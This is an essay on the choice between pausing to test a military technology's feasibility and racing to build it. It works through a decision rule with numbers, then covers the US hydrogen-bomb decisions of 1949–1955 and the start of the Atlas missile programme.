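# Pausing to Test Feasibility or Racing Ahead in Military Technology, from the Hydrogen Bomb to Advanced AI

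## The choice between testing first and racing ahead

Military technology often turns out harder or costlier to develop than its sponsors expected. When that happens, a government or company can pause to test whether the technology works, or press on for fear that a rival will get there first. The United States faced this choice over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and has faced it since over missiles, aircraft and missile defence. Governments and companies now face it over the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Economists were studying the problem closely by about 1960, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

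Suppose a defence ministry wants a sensor that can find submerged submarines from an aircraft. Its physicists have done this once, in calm water. Building a fleet of aircraft with the sensor would take six years. A year of trials in rough seas would show whether the sensor works where submarines operate, for less than a tenth of the fleet's price. But a rival state has a laboratory working on the same idea, and a year's delay might let the rival equip its own aircraft first. The admirals want to order the fleet now, while the treasury wants to run the trials.

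The trials are a *feasibility test*, which checks whether a technology can do its job at an acceptable cost before the sponsor commits most of the money. Delaying the order until they finish is a *pause*, which differs from cancellation because the programme continues. Ordering at once would be *concurrency*, which means starting production or deployment before development and testing have ended. If the fleet's estimated cost later rises above the approved baseline, that is *cost growth*. In the United States, enough cost growth triggers a review required by the Nunn-McCurdy law.

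A *lead* is the time by which one side has a working capability before its rival. The capability has to be specified, since a state can be ahead in laboratory detection and behind in equipped aircraft. A *follower advantage* is whatever the later developer saves by learning from the first one's results, mistakes or leaks. A *gate* is a test that a programme must pass before officials release more money or grant further permission. A *sunk cost* is money already spent that cannot be recovered. In a *security dilemma*, one state's effort to be safer makes another feel less safe and respond in kind.

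The United States has long practised concurrency, which means starting production of a weapon before its development is finished. The Air Force put the C-5A cargo aircraft into production before fully testing it, then spent 12 years and about $1.3 billion correcting the wings, according to *Weapons Acquisition* (1992), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO saw value in some overlap, because proving a critical production technique during development can prevent problems in manufacturing. The Pentagon had tried the opposite policy, called "fly-before-buy", in the early 1970s. *The Costly Alternative to Controlling Cost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the reduced range of the Minuteman I missile as an example of how concurrency can reduce performance.

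### Three questions that people run together

The admirals and the treasury are arguing about whether the sensor works, whether it is worth its price, and whether the rival will have it first.

Supporters of a new device usually offer the assurance that it is "technically feasible". Two RAND economists, Marshall and Meckling, considered the phrase nearly worthless in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962). If it means only that no law of physics forbids the device, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund it, because almost anything is achievable at some cost and by some date. If it means that the cost and date are attractive, nobody can check the claim until somebody states them. A useful feasibility test therefore needs a stated level of performance, a price and a deadline.

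A weapon can work and still offer too little improvement to justify buying it. The US Army spent $2 billion on the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, and produced 64 of a planned 614 before realistic combat trials showed that it barely improved on the Army's existing air defences. The Secretary of Defense then ended the programme, as GAO recounts.

Planners can underestimate or overestimate a rival. Marshall and Meckling admitted that American planners around 1950 had not foreseen how fast the Soviet Union would develop nuclear warheads and ballistic missiles. They added that planners had overestimated enemy weapons on other occasions, such as the air battle over Taiwan, where the American-supplied side turned out to be overwhelmingly better equipped. A rival's working device is good evidence that a weapon is feasible, but it is easy to read too much into a rival's spending, which shows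 only that the rival hopes the weapon will work.

### A decision rule

Suppose the sensor works with probability p and is worth V if it does. The fleet costs C. The trials cost T and delay the fleet. With probability q, the rival exploits the delay and the ministry loses value L. Assume for now that the trials show for certain whether the sensor works, and that a ministry that races ahead finds out only after it has paid C.

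Racing costs C whether or not the sensor works. Testing first saves that sum in every case where it does not, so the expected saving is (1 − p)C. Against this, the ministry always pays T. It also risks losing L, but only if the sensor works, because nobody can win a race to a device that does not function. That makes the expected loss pqL. Testing first beats racing when

(1 − p)C > T + pqL

Racing is worth pV − C on average, and testing first is worth p(V − C − qL) − T. Subtracting one from the other gives the same result. The pV terms cancel because, under either plan, the ministry ends up with a working sensor if one is possible. So a weapon's enormous value is a reason to race only to the extent that delay would destroy some of that value.

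Take V = 100, C = 60, T = 5 and L = 40, in any unit of money.

| Chance that it works (p) | Worth of racing | Worth of testing first | Testing beats racing if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | 15 − 20q | anything at all |
| 0.6 | 0 | 19 − 24q | below 79% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 23 − 28q | below 46% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 27 − 32q | below 22% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 31 − 36q | below 3% |

When p = 0.5, the expected saving from testing is 30, while the trials and the lost lead together take away at most 25, so testing is better however likely the rival is to profit. When p = 0.9, the expected saving is only 6 and the trials take away 5, so testing is better only if the rival's chance of profiting is below one in 36. With these figures, the rival's chances affect the choice only when p is between 0.55 and about 0.92. Below that range testing is always better, and above it racing is better even without a rival, because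 the trials use up more than the expected saving.

The better of the two options can still lose money, though. At even odds, racing loses 10 on average, and testing first also loses money once q passes 75 per cent. A ministry that believes those numbers should probably neither test nor race.

Much depends on whether T is small, a question central to Klein's argument in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962). If the only way to learn whether a $100 million project will succeed is to spend the $100 million, a decision-maker may as well act on the first estimates. If $15 or $20 million would remove much of the doubt, it makes sense to spend that first and eliminate bad options early. Klein drew on about fifty case studies of military projects and thought the second case was the usual one. With jet engines, a preliminary model costing $5 to $15 million allowed far better predictions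 than a paper design, although serious problems could still appear after more than $150 million had been spent. Under the rule, if the sensor trials cost a fifth of the fleet's price, T would be 12, and testing could never be the better choice once p reached 0.8.

### What the rule leaves out

Real tests are imperfect. The economist Frederic Scherer, commenting on Klein's paper, reported that doubts about basic feasibility fall sharply early in development, while doubts about reliability, running costs and military usefulness often last until near the end. Klein's radar cases fit this pattern. Nearly all of the dozen American programmes he examined used principles that engineers understood by 1945, and in all but two the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. An early trial may therefore show whether a system works at all without showing whether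 it is worth having. If the sea trials caught only half of the failures, the expected saving would halve, and at p = 0.7 the highest rival risk at which testing is still worthwhile would fall from 46 per cent to 14 per cent.

A negative result can also mislead, or at least become outdated. In November 1942, the wartime atomic bomb project gave up on the centrifuge, a machine for separating the uranium a bomb needs, because it had proved intractable. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

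The ministry could also combine the two approaches by running its trials and, in the same year, ordering the aircraft parts that take longest to make. Suppose these long-lead parts cost 10 of the 60, are worthless if the sensor fails, and halve the loss from delay. At p = 0.8 and q = 25 per cent, the mixture is worth 21, compared with 20 for racing and 19 for testing alone. This limited, deliberate concurrency is the best option only because the early order is small.

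Klein and Scherer disagreed about how much haste harms a weapon. Scherer held that when a need is urgent and a service rushes a weapon into production, it typically gives up just a few percentage points of speed, range or accuracy. Klein asked whether those percentage points included whether the weapon worked. He fully supported rushing aircraft and missiles into test, which he called "an entirely different matter from rushing them into production". Whoever was right about production, a government frightened of a rival can respond by testing sooner to get answers sooner.

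Delay costs money even when there is no rival. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer takes this to be about overheads, and in that sense it is true of programmes that run slower than they need to, because a team costs money every month it exists. Delay also means maintaining old equipment for longer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how late deliveries of new tanker aircraft force the Pentagon to spend heavily on keeping 40- or 50-year-old tankers in the air. A fair value for T includes these costs as well as the cost of the trials themselves.

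The rule's largest omission is the rival's reaction, because it treats q as fixed when the ministry's own choice can change it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, whatever the first state intended. If the ministry orders its fleet because it fears a race, it endangers the rival's submarines and gives the rival a new reason to hurry, which can start the race it feared.

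Jervis gives the example of a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. The memorandum favoured building, because the worst result would be wasted money, whereas waiting might leave Britain exposed. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis judged that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Planners leave out the same possibility whenever they assume that a rival's programme will go ahead whatever their own side does.

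How large a loss a state can withstand matters as much as how likely the loss is. Jervis argues that states with a margin of safety can wait to see what a rival does before they respond. He cites the debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates believed a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. In terms of the rule, they disagreed about L. In the sensor example L is 40, which already equals the whole profit on a working fleet. If L were 400, then at even odds testing would beat racing only if q were below 12.5 per cent. Anyone who expects catastrophe from coming second will race even on quite poor odds, and will be right to do so if that expectation is correct.

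The rival may be stuck too, because its engineers face the same physics. Bad news about one's own programme is therefore usually some reason to lower q along with p. Political news can also lower q. As the Cold War wound down, GAO's *Weapon Systems* (May 1990) argued that the changed security situation allowed the Pentagon to wait until it knew more about whether its weapons would work before committing to buy them.

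### Parallel development as a hedge

A developer can partly avoid the conflict between speed and knowledge by testing several designs at once. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, worked out that this is worthwhile when the technical advance is large, when nobody can tell which design is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

Scherer retells a later numerical example of Nelson's about developing a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It turns out to be either a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, or a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The chance of a good one is 40 per cent. A developer who builds a single prototype and finishes it regardless will spend $90 million and 58 months on average. Building two side by side and finishing the better one lowers the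 averages to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the chance that both are poor is only 36 per cent. A third and fourth prototype save more time but raise the expected cost. If each month of delay does $1 million of harm, it is best to build three.

Scherer pointed out that Nelson had not considered building prototypes one after another and stopping as soon as a good one appears. With up to three in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million and the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Compared with that plan, building two prototypes in parallel saves about 15 months for an extra $7.6 million, roughly half a million dollars a month. Whether this is a bargain depends on what a month is worth, which depends partly on the rival. Scherer and Merton Peck had made the general point in their 1962 book *The Weapons Acquisition Process*. Past a certain pace, extra speed costs extra money, and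 the more valuable the finished weapon, the more speed is worth buying. Their measure of value included the months of use lost to a delay, with or without a competitor.

The atomic bomb project is the best-known example of parallel development. In 1942 American officials backed five methods of producing the bomb's explosive material, expecting each to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production. They also kept developing two bomb designs until the end of the war. However, in his comment on Klein, Scherer warned that parallel work spreads scarce talent thinly and said he had seen project managers overwhelmed by too many options. Parallel work is a hedge for programmes whose early, uncertain stage is cheap. For the submarine sensor, it would mean taking two or three designs to sea in the same year, but it would not justify ordering two or three fleets.

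### Why estimates start low and programmes survive

The rule works only if its numbers are accurate, and the people who supply them usually want the programme to go ahead. Marshall and Meckling found that, for 22 American weapons, the latest estimate of production cost averaged about 2.4 or 3.2 times the earliest, depending on who adjusted for inflation and quantity. The errors were largest for the weapons that required the greatest technical advances.

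They had a simple explanation for why the estimates were too low. Most military contracts were cost-plus: the government reimbursed the contractor's costs and added a fee. A contractor who won such a contract with a low bid faced little penalty when the true cost emerged. The armed services accepted low bids because they needed the Pentagon and Congress to back the project. Thirty years later GAO described much the same arrangement and stressed that nobody in it was behaving irrationally. A sponsor who reports risks candidly invites cuts, and the money goes to a less candid sponsor. Even when people are honest, selection adds to the bias, because a project is more likely to win approval if its estimate is too low than if it is too high.

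Scherer and Klein differed on how much of the error in estimates came from salesmanship and how much from real ignorance. Scherer guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical trouble explained less than 30 per cent of the overruns and delays his Harvard group had studied. Klein disagreed. He replied that the right decision usually looks clear in retrospect, and that an official who knows estimates run low still does not know whether a particular system will cost one and a half times its estimate or three times. Marshall and Meckling's figures partly support both men. The average error was large, which suggests bias, and a standard multiplier could correct for it. But the errors also varied widely from weapon to weapon, and the only way to resolve that uncertainty is to carry development further.

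In the sensor example, a sponsor who overstates p as 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the highest rival risk at which testing is still worthwhile from 46 per cent to 3 per cent. Understating C has a similar effect because it reduces what the trials might save. GAO also noted a tendency to overstate future threats, which inflates q. All three errors favour racing, and the same people often have a motive to make all of them.

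Once a project is partly paid for, continuing can be rational even if the project was a bad bet at the start, because only the remaining cost matters. Suppose the ministry has raced, has spent 40 of its 60, and now learns that the sensor's chances are only 0.3. An expected 30 did not justify spending 60 on the fleet, but it does justify spending the remaining 20. Pausing would still be better than pressing on here, unless q were above 75 per cent. Because early spending lowers the cost left to pay, sponsors have a reason to spend quickly. The fallacy is to treat the 40 already spent as itself a reason to continue. GAO observed that time and money already invested become a compelling argument for continuing, and that serious defects tend to surface just when a programme has gathered enough supporters to be almost unstoppable.

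The standard remedy is gates, reviews that a project must pass before it gets more money. GAO's 2026 review contrasts the Pentagon's budget process, which rewards officials for awarding large contracts early, with leading commercial firms that reassess each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic working design. The US Navy, by contrast, ordered six Constellation frigates, for more than $3.4 billion, before completing the basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

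A required test is useless if the programme's sponsor can change the standard for passing. In 1989 the Pentagon approved first production of the Airborne Self-Protection Jammer, a device to shield Navy aircraft, despite marginal test results, and set a reliability standard for the second batch. When software faults threatened to make the jammer miss that standard, the Navy redefined it to exclude them, and the jammer passed. The Pentagon's review board knew of the change but approved the second batch, and its chairman cited the need to avoid a break in production. In December 1992 the jammer failed independent testing and the programme ended, with 136 of about 600 planned units under contract.

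The Pentagon's current fast track for new weapons, which aims to finish prototypes or first deliveries within five years, has not strictly required programmes to have mature technology when they join. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology at the time. GAO recommended that such programmes either start with proven technologies or develop the unproven ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

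## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Most American atomic scientists had expected this to take four or five years from the end of the war, and the explosion came four years and six weeks after the first American test. Herbert York (1975), a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that nearly everyone in government was still astonished. He thought most officials had either forgotten the scientists' estimate or never heard it.

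Most of the proposed responses were to produce more uranium, more atomic bombs and more ways to deliver them. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his allies instead asked for the fastest possible development of a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atoms, and its supporters expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

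In Teller's design, an atomic bomb would heat one part of a mass of liquid deuterium, a cheap, heavy form of hydrogen, and the burning would spread through the rest. Nobody knew whether the deuterium would ignite and then produce heat faster than it lost it. Because deuterium is so hard to ignite, the designers planned to add tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that fuses more easily, but they didn't know how much they would need. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, explains in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 (Bethe 1989), that no computer of the time could do the full calculation. The laboratory planned the calculation in 1948 and had nearly finished the mathematics by December 1949, but an adequate machine arrived only in mid-1952.

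### The advice of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, who met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The committee judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It warned that only exploding a device would show whether a given design worked, and that it might take many tests to find a working design or to establish beyond reasonable doubt that none existed. The committee thought it impossible to estimate the cost, and could not say whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs.

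This looks like the bad case in Klein's argument about development, in which the only informative test costs nearly as much as the project. The committee was right that only an explosion could prove that a design would work. But it underrated theoretical studies when it wrote that they could not be decisive, because a calculation might still show cheaply that a design would fail.

All eight committee members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb and hoped the world could avoid the weapon. They still asked for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use. They also strongly backed the "booster", an atomic bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel, which Los Alamos already planned to test in 1951. York emphasizes their support for the booster because it shows that the committee was willing to study fusion and objected to one use of it.

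The members disagreed over how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex saying the United States should never build it. They feared it "might become a weapon of genocide". They thought it uncertain whether the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and argued that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet Super about as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs as with a Super of its own. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

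Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, condemned the weapon even more strongly in their minority annex, but also proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test, and nobody could be sure of having the weapon without testing it.

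The five commissioners then split three to two against the Super. In their memorandum, *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949), they repeated the better-than-even odds and estimated that development would take at least three years. They thought the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb in about the same time. They also noted that by 1956 the Super might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by putting the same effort into atomic bombs. Henry Smyth, who voted against the Super, pointed out that a decision to hold off would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

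### The case for racing, and Truman's decision

Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour, gave nearly the same odds as the scientists he disagreed with. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that producing the weapon "appears to be feasible", meaning a better than 50-50 chance. He disagreed with them about the timing and about the Soviet Union. He thought development might take about two years, and that a Soviet effort begun some years earlier might be close to finished. If only the United States renounced the weapon, he argued, the Soviet Union could end up as the only country that had it. He did not expect the Soviet leadership to believe an American renunciation or to follow a moral example.

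Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a much longer argument, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, in which he accused the opponents of inconsistency. He argued that they could not single out the Super as uniquely horrifying while doubting that it had more military value than existing bombs. He expected success by early 1952 at a cost of $200 or $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime atomic project, although the scientific advisers had just said that the cost could not be estimated. The prospect of detecting a Soviet test did not reassure him, because by then the United States might be too far behind to catch up.

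Strauss and the committee both put the chance of success at a little over half, while McMahon thought success highly probable. The larger disagreement, which Jervis noticed, was over how much the country would lose by coming second. The committee's majority thought the atomic stockpile would make up for that loss, whereas McMahon wrote that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

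Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Acheson concluded that the country had to find out whether the weapon was feasible. An early draft of the group's recommendation reserved the decision on development for later, which would have required a separate decision to move from research to the weapon. Acheson removed that paragraph to satisfy the Secretary of Defense.

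The three met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". In public he said only that he had told the commission to continue its work. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out programme. Between the two orders, the British had revealed that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) find in *The H-Bomb* that the Fuchs case definitely influenced the March order.

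Bethe later described an option that nobody presented to Truman, which was to intensify theoretical work on the Super while holding off on major hardware. This would have given the government time to think without delaying laboratory work. It would have been a pause in the strict sense, and the events of 1950 suggest it would have been a good choice.

### What the crash programme found

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett checked by hand, on their own initiative, how much tritium the Super would need. They soon found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong and that the bomb would need an enormous amount. Tritium comes from the same reactors that make plutonium for atomic bombs. According to Hirsch and Mathews, a reactor that produced one kilogram of tritium could instead have produced about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a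 dozen atomic bombs. Building a Super that needed a lot of tritium would therefore have left the United States with fewer atomic bombs.

That summer Ulam and Fermi studied the other unknown, whether the fuel would keep burning once lit, and concluded that it probably would not. In a secret history written in 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained, Bethe wrote that, barring surprises from a more detailed calculation, "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong".

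In August 1950 Teller and John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, reviewed the programme at Los Alamos and reported that, six months into an intensified national effort, it was still impossible to say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or made economic sense. They also acknowledged that only a minor part of the laboratory's effort had gone into finding out whether deuterium would keep burning. Most had gone into preparing George, a test planned for the spring of 1951 in which a large atomic bomb would ignite a small amount of deuterium and tritium.

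Teller saw the George test as a pilot plant, and believed that without it nobody would have had the confidence to choose among designs. Bethe thought it was largely irrelevant by the time Los Alamos fired it, because hardly anyone doubted that it would work and the difficulties were in other parts of the problem. Another physicist compared it to "using a blast furnace to light a match". I think Bethe was more nearly right if the test is judged as a way to learn whether the classical Super was possible.

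The decisive check on the classical Super, as people later called Teller's first design, took a few people a few months, so T in the decision rule was tiny. The check could also have come sooner. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Ulam's calculations used data available before Truman's decision, and Richard Garwin, who designed an experiment to measure the fusion reactions, believed the measurement could have come earlier too. If the government had ordered those calculations in the autumn of 1949, it would have learned that Teller's design was a bad one before it committed itself in public.

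A pause to test feasibility might have led the United States to conclude, wrongly, that the hydrogen bomb was not feasible. By Bethe's account, the results of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to abandon it. Early in 1951, however, Ulam thought of using one atomic bomb to compress a second device. Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation for the compression, and the two men wrote up their ideas that March. Compressed fuel burned far more efficiently and did not need large amounts of tritium. The Teller-Ulam design is the basis of modern hydrogen bombs.

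The advisory committee accepted the new idea almost at once. Oppenheimer later said that the committee would never have opposed the programme if the idea had been proposed in 1949. Bethe compared the surprise to the discovery of fission and warned officials against expecting similar miracles elsewhere.

In the 1950s many Americans believed that opponents of the hydrogen bomb had nearly made the country lose its nuclear superiority. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that two Washington journalists blamed the opposition for part of an unnecessary delay. Bethe denied that any years had been lost. A hydrogen bomb needed a highly developed atomic bomb to set it off, and Los Alamos had nothing good enough until 1950 or 1951. Designing one also required fast computers, which came into use from 1951. Wheeler's group at Princeton used them to predict the power of the first full test to within 30 per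 cent, according to the biographical memoir *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019).

### The tests of 1952 to 1955

A nuclear explosion's yield is the energy it releases, measured by the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10.4 megatons | First test of the Teller-Ulam design, too heavy to be a weapon |
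| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb with no fusion fuel |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Bomb with layers of fission and fusion fuel, small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Teller-Ulam device that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet two-stage bomb, small enough for an aircraft |

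The American dates come from York. Mike's yield comes from *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British physicist, which also gives the device's weight as 82 tons. The Soviet figures come from *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), which also reports that the Soviet designers deliberately set off RDS-37 at half its expected power.

Who led, and by how much, depends on the capability. The United States was three years ahead in producing a multi-megaton explosion, but only about 21 months ahead in testing a multi-megaton device suited to an aircraft. Wellerstein and Geist note that after Joe 4 the Soviet Union could in one sense claim to be ahead, because it had an air-droppable bomb that used fusion, while Mike was an experimental apparatus. The claim had little military significance, since about a fifth of Joe 4's energy came from fusion, its design scaled up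 poorly, and King was already more powerful.

The American tests of 1954 also led towards the lighter warheads that made long-range missiles practical.

### York's two alternative worlds

York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He allowed for a happy outcome, in which the idea came late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to negotiate the weapon away, but gave it much less than an even chance. His main argument concerns two less happy worlds, and it rests on five premises:

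1. The United States gives up the Super in 1950 but follows the rest of the committee's advice, so that its atomic bombs improve at least as fast as they did in reality.
2. The Soviet Union ignores this restraint and tests Joe 4 in August 1953, as it really did.
3. The United States has already tested King, so Joe 4 brings the Soviet Union level in the damage a single bomb can do, and no further.
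4. American scientists detect Joe 4 and see that it used fusion, and the government starts a crash programme with wider support than the one of 1950.
5. That programme takes no longer than the real one, which puts an American Mike in April 1956 at the latest. Better computers and the booster experiments might bring it forward to September 1955.

The two worlds differ only in the date of the first Soviet superbomb. In the "worst plausible" world it comes in November 1955, as in reality, and the two countries get the superbomb within months of each other. In the "most probable" world it comes in 1957 or 1958, because there is no American explosion from which Soviet scientists could learn that a much better design exists. York added that a country needs several years after a prototype to build a large stock of weapons, and that the United States had more factories for building one.

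Soviet records released since York wrote weaken his "most probable" world. Wellerstein and Geist find no sign in them that Soviet scientists knew how the American bombs worked. Fuchs had passed on detailed accounts of the American work up to 1946, but that work was of limited value. The first Soviet record of the two-stage idea is a short memo of January 1954 by Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich, with a sketch in which an atomic bomb compresses what looks like the layered device from Joe 4. If the Soviet Union reached the idea through its own earlier bomb, it could have done so on much the same schedule without Mike. The records do not rule out that Mike encouraged Soviet scientists by showing that a ten-megaton explosion was possible, but York's delay of two or three years now looks like a guess.

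This objection doesn't affect his "worst plausible" world, which already assumes the real Soviet date. That scenario could still fail if the fifth premise is wrong. In *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, Wellerstein (2012) asks whether Teller and Ulam would have found their idea without the crash programme, and observes that they did not come up with it by sitting around idly.

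The evidence is mixed on whether the crash programme led to the new design. Ulam thought of compression while trying to improve atomic bombs, work that the committee wanted to expand. Bethe was sure that concentrated effort on the classical Super would never have led to the new design. But he also thought that Teller's despair at the failure of 1950 drove him to an invention he might not have made in calmer conditions. The George test, though irrelevant to the original question, happened to use radiation to carry energy from the atomic bomb to the fusion fuel, and Teller took this further. At least half of the idea therefore owed something to the crash programme.

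The real American programme took 20 months to get from the Teller-Ulam paper to the Mike test. If the American programme of 1953 had not found the idea itself and had learned it in early 1956 from the debris of the Soviet test, then at the same pace it would have tested its equivalent of Mike in late 1957, two years behind the Soviet Union. York's claim that the two countries would have finished at the same time is therefore less certain than he made it sound.

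Wellerstein and York both think the United States had enough other forces to deter an attack even if it had been two years behind on the hydrogen bomb. By Wellerstein's figures, it had 3,057 nuclear weapons in 1955 to the Soviet Union's 200. It also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. Bundy agreed with York on the technical case but not on the politics. He thought a president who had renounced the weapon and then watched the Soviet Union test one would have suffered the heaviest political damage, which is a real harm to a president but different from the annihilation McMahon feared.

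### The proposal to postpone the first test

A second chance to pause came in 1952, when the Teller-Ulam design was nearly ready to test. Teller had wanted the test four to six months before the November date Los Alamos proposed. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, wanted it later. Bush and Oppenheimer sat on a panel advising the State Department on disarmament. Its other members included Allen Dulles of the CIA, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952).

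Bush took his case to Acheson. He believed that the only agreement then possible with the Soviet Union was one to stop testing, and that the first full test would end the chance of it. Such an agreement needed no inspectors, because each side would know at once if the other broke it. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something similar in 1949, but Bundy found no sign that anyone in government had studied their proposal or asked them to explain it further.

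McMahon had objected that a country that learned of a violation from the explosion would already be behind, and his objection applied here too. Bundy answered that a test ban would have let both sides continue theoretical work, which would have shortened the time needed to catch up. By the autumn of 1952 the United States had a finished device, so its delay in responding to a Soviet test might have been short. Nobody can say whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and Bundy did not claim that he would.

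Acheson declined to try to change the plan, and Los Alamos fired Mike three days before the presidential election. A postponement of six months or a year would have shortened a three-year lead but probably not eliminated it, though nobody in Washington could have known that then. At the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 hearings on Oppenheimer's security clearance, his accusers cited his opposition to the test's timing as evidence against him.

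### What the fallout gave away

Bush and Oppenheimer also wanted to wait because they thought Soviet scientists would learn something about the bomb from its radioactive debris. Bush had chaired the panel that reviewed American findings on the first Soviet atomic explosion, and he knew that debris had revealed the type of bomb and how its makers had built it. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the debris from Mike could have revealed the most important fact, that the fuel had burned under strong compression. Bethe told them that a competent group could have worked this out, and that he would have expected the Soviet Union to need about three years to turn the knowledge into a bomb.

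That would be a large follower advantage, but the Soviet evidence is against it. In the secret report *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) describe the debris they collected between March and June 1954 as the first that Soviet scientists had studied comprehensively. By then Sakharov and Zel'dovich had already written their memo. Soviet scientists had captured some debris from Mike in March 1953, months after the explosion, but its radioactivity was about a hundredth of what the laboratory wanted for a thorough analysis. Wellerstein and Geist add that even after designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle, which would be odd if they had copied it.

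Britain is the better example. Its government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, after the American and Soviet tests increased the pressure to follow. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found the secret of compression in debris from the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had given them the samples to get their opinion.

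## The Atlas missile and the nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began work on two ways to strike the Soviet Union from bases in the United States. One was a ballistic missile, which rises above the atmosphere under rocket power and then falls on its target. The other was a bomber powered by a nuclear reactor so that it could stay in the air for days. The missile became Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and entered service in 1959. The bomber never flew on nuclear power, and President Kennedy ended the programme in 1961 after it had cost about a billion dollars. Supporters of both projects warned that the Soviet Union might build such weapons first.

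### A lighter warhead

The Air Force cancelled its first long-range rocket project in 1947, and for more than three years the United States had no ICBM programme. The contractor, Convair, used leftover contract money for three test launches. It then spent its own money on tanks that internal pressure held in shape, steering by redirecting the rocket's thrust, and a warhead that separated in flight.

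In January 1951 the Air Force hired Convair again, for a six-month, $500,000 study. According to the Air Force historian Neufeld (1990), the missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and typically land within 1,500 feet of its target. The atomic warhead was so heavy that only an enormous rocket could carry it that far, and it destroyed too small an area to allow a wide miss.

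The hydrogen bomb eased both problems. In 1953 Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's special assistant for research, grew alarmed at intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles and at the Soviet test of a hydrogen device that August. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reviewed the Air Force's long-range missiles and reported on 10 February 1954. It expected hydrogen warheads to become light enough for a much smaller rocket and powerful enough to destroy a target even if the missile missed by two or three nautical miles, at least eight times the old allowance. Time's *Science* column, describing the committee's conclusions, said it was reasonable to suppose that the Soviet Union was working on an ICBM too.

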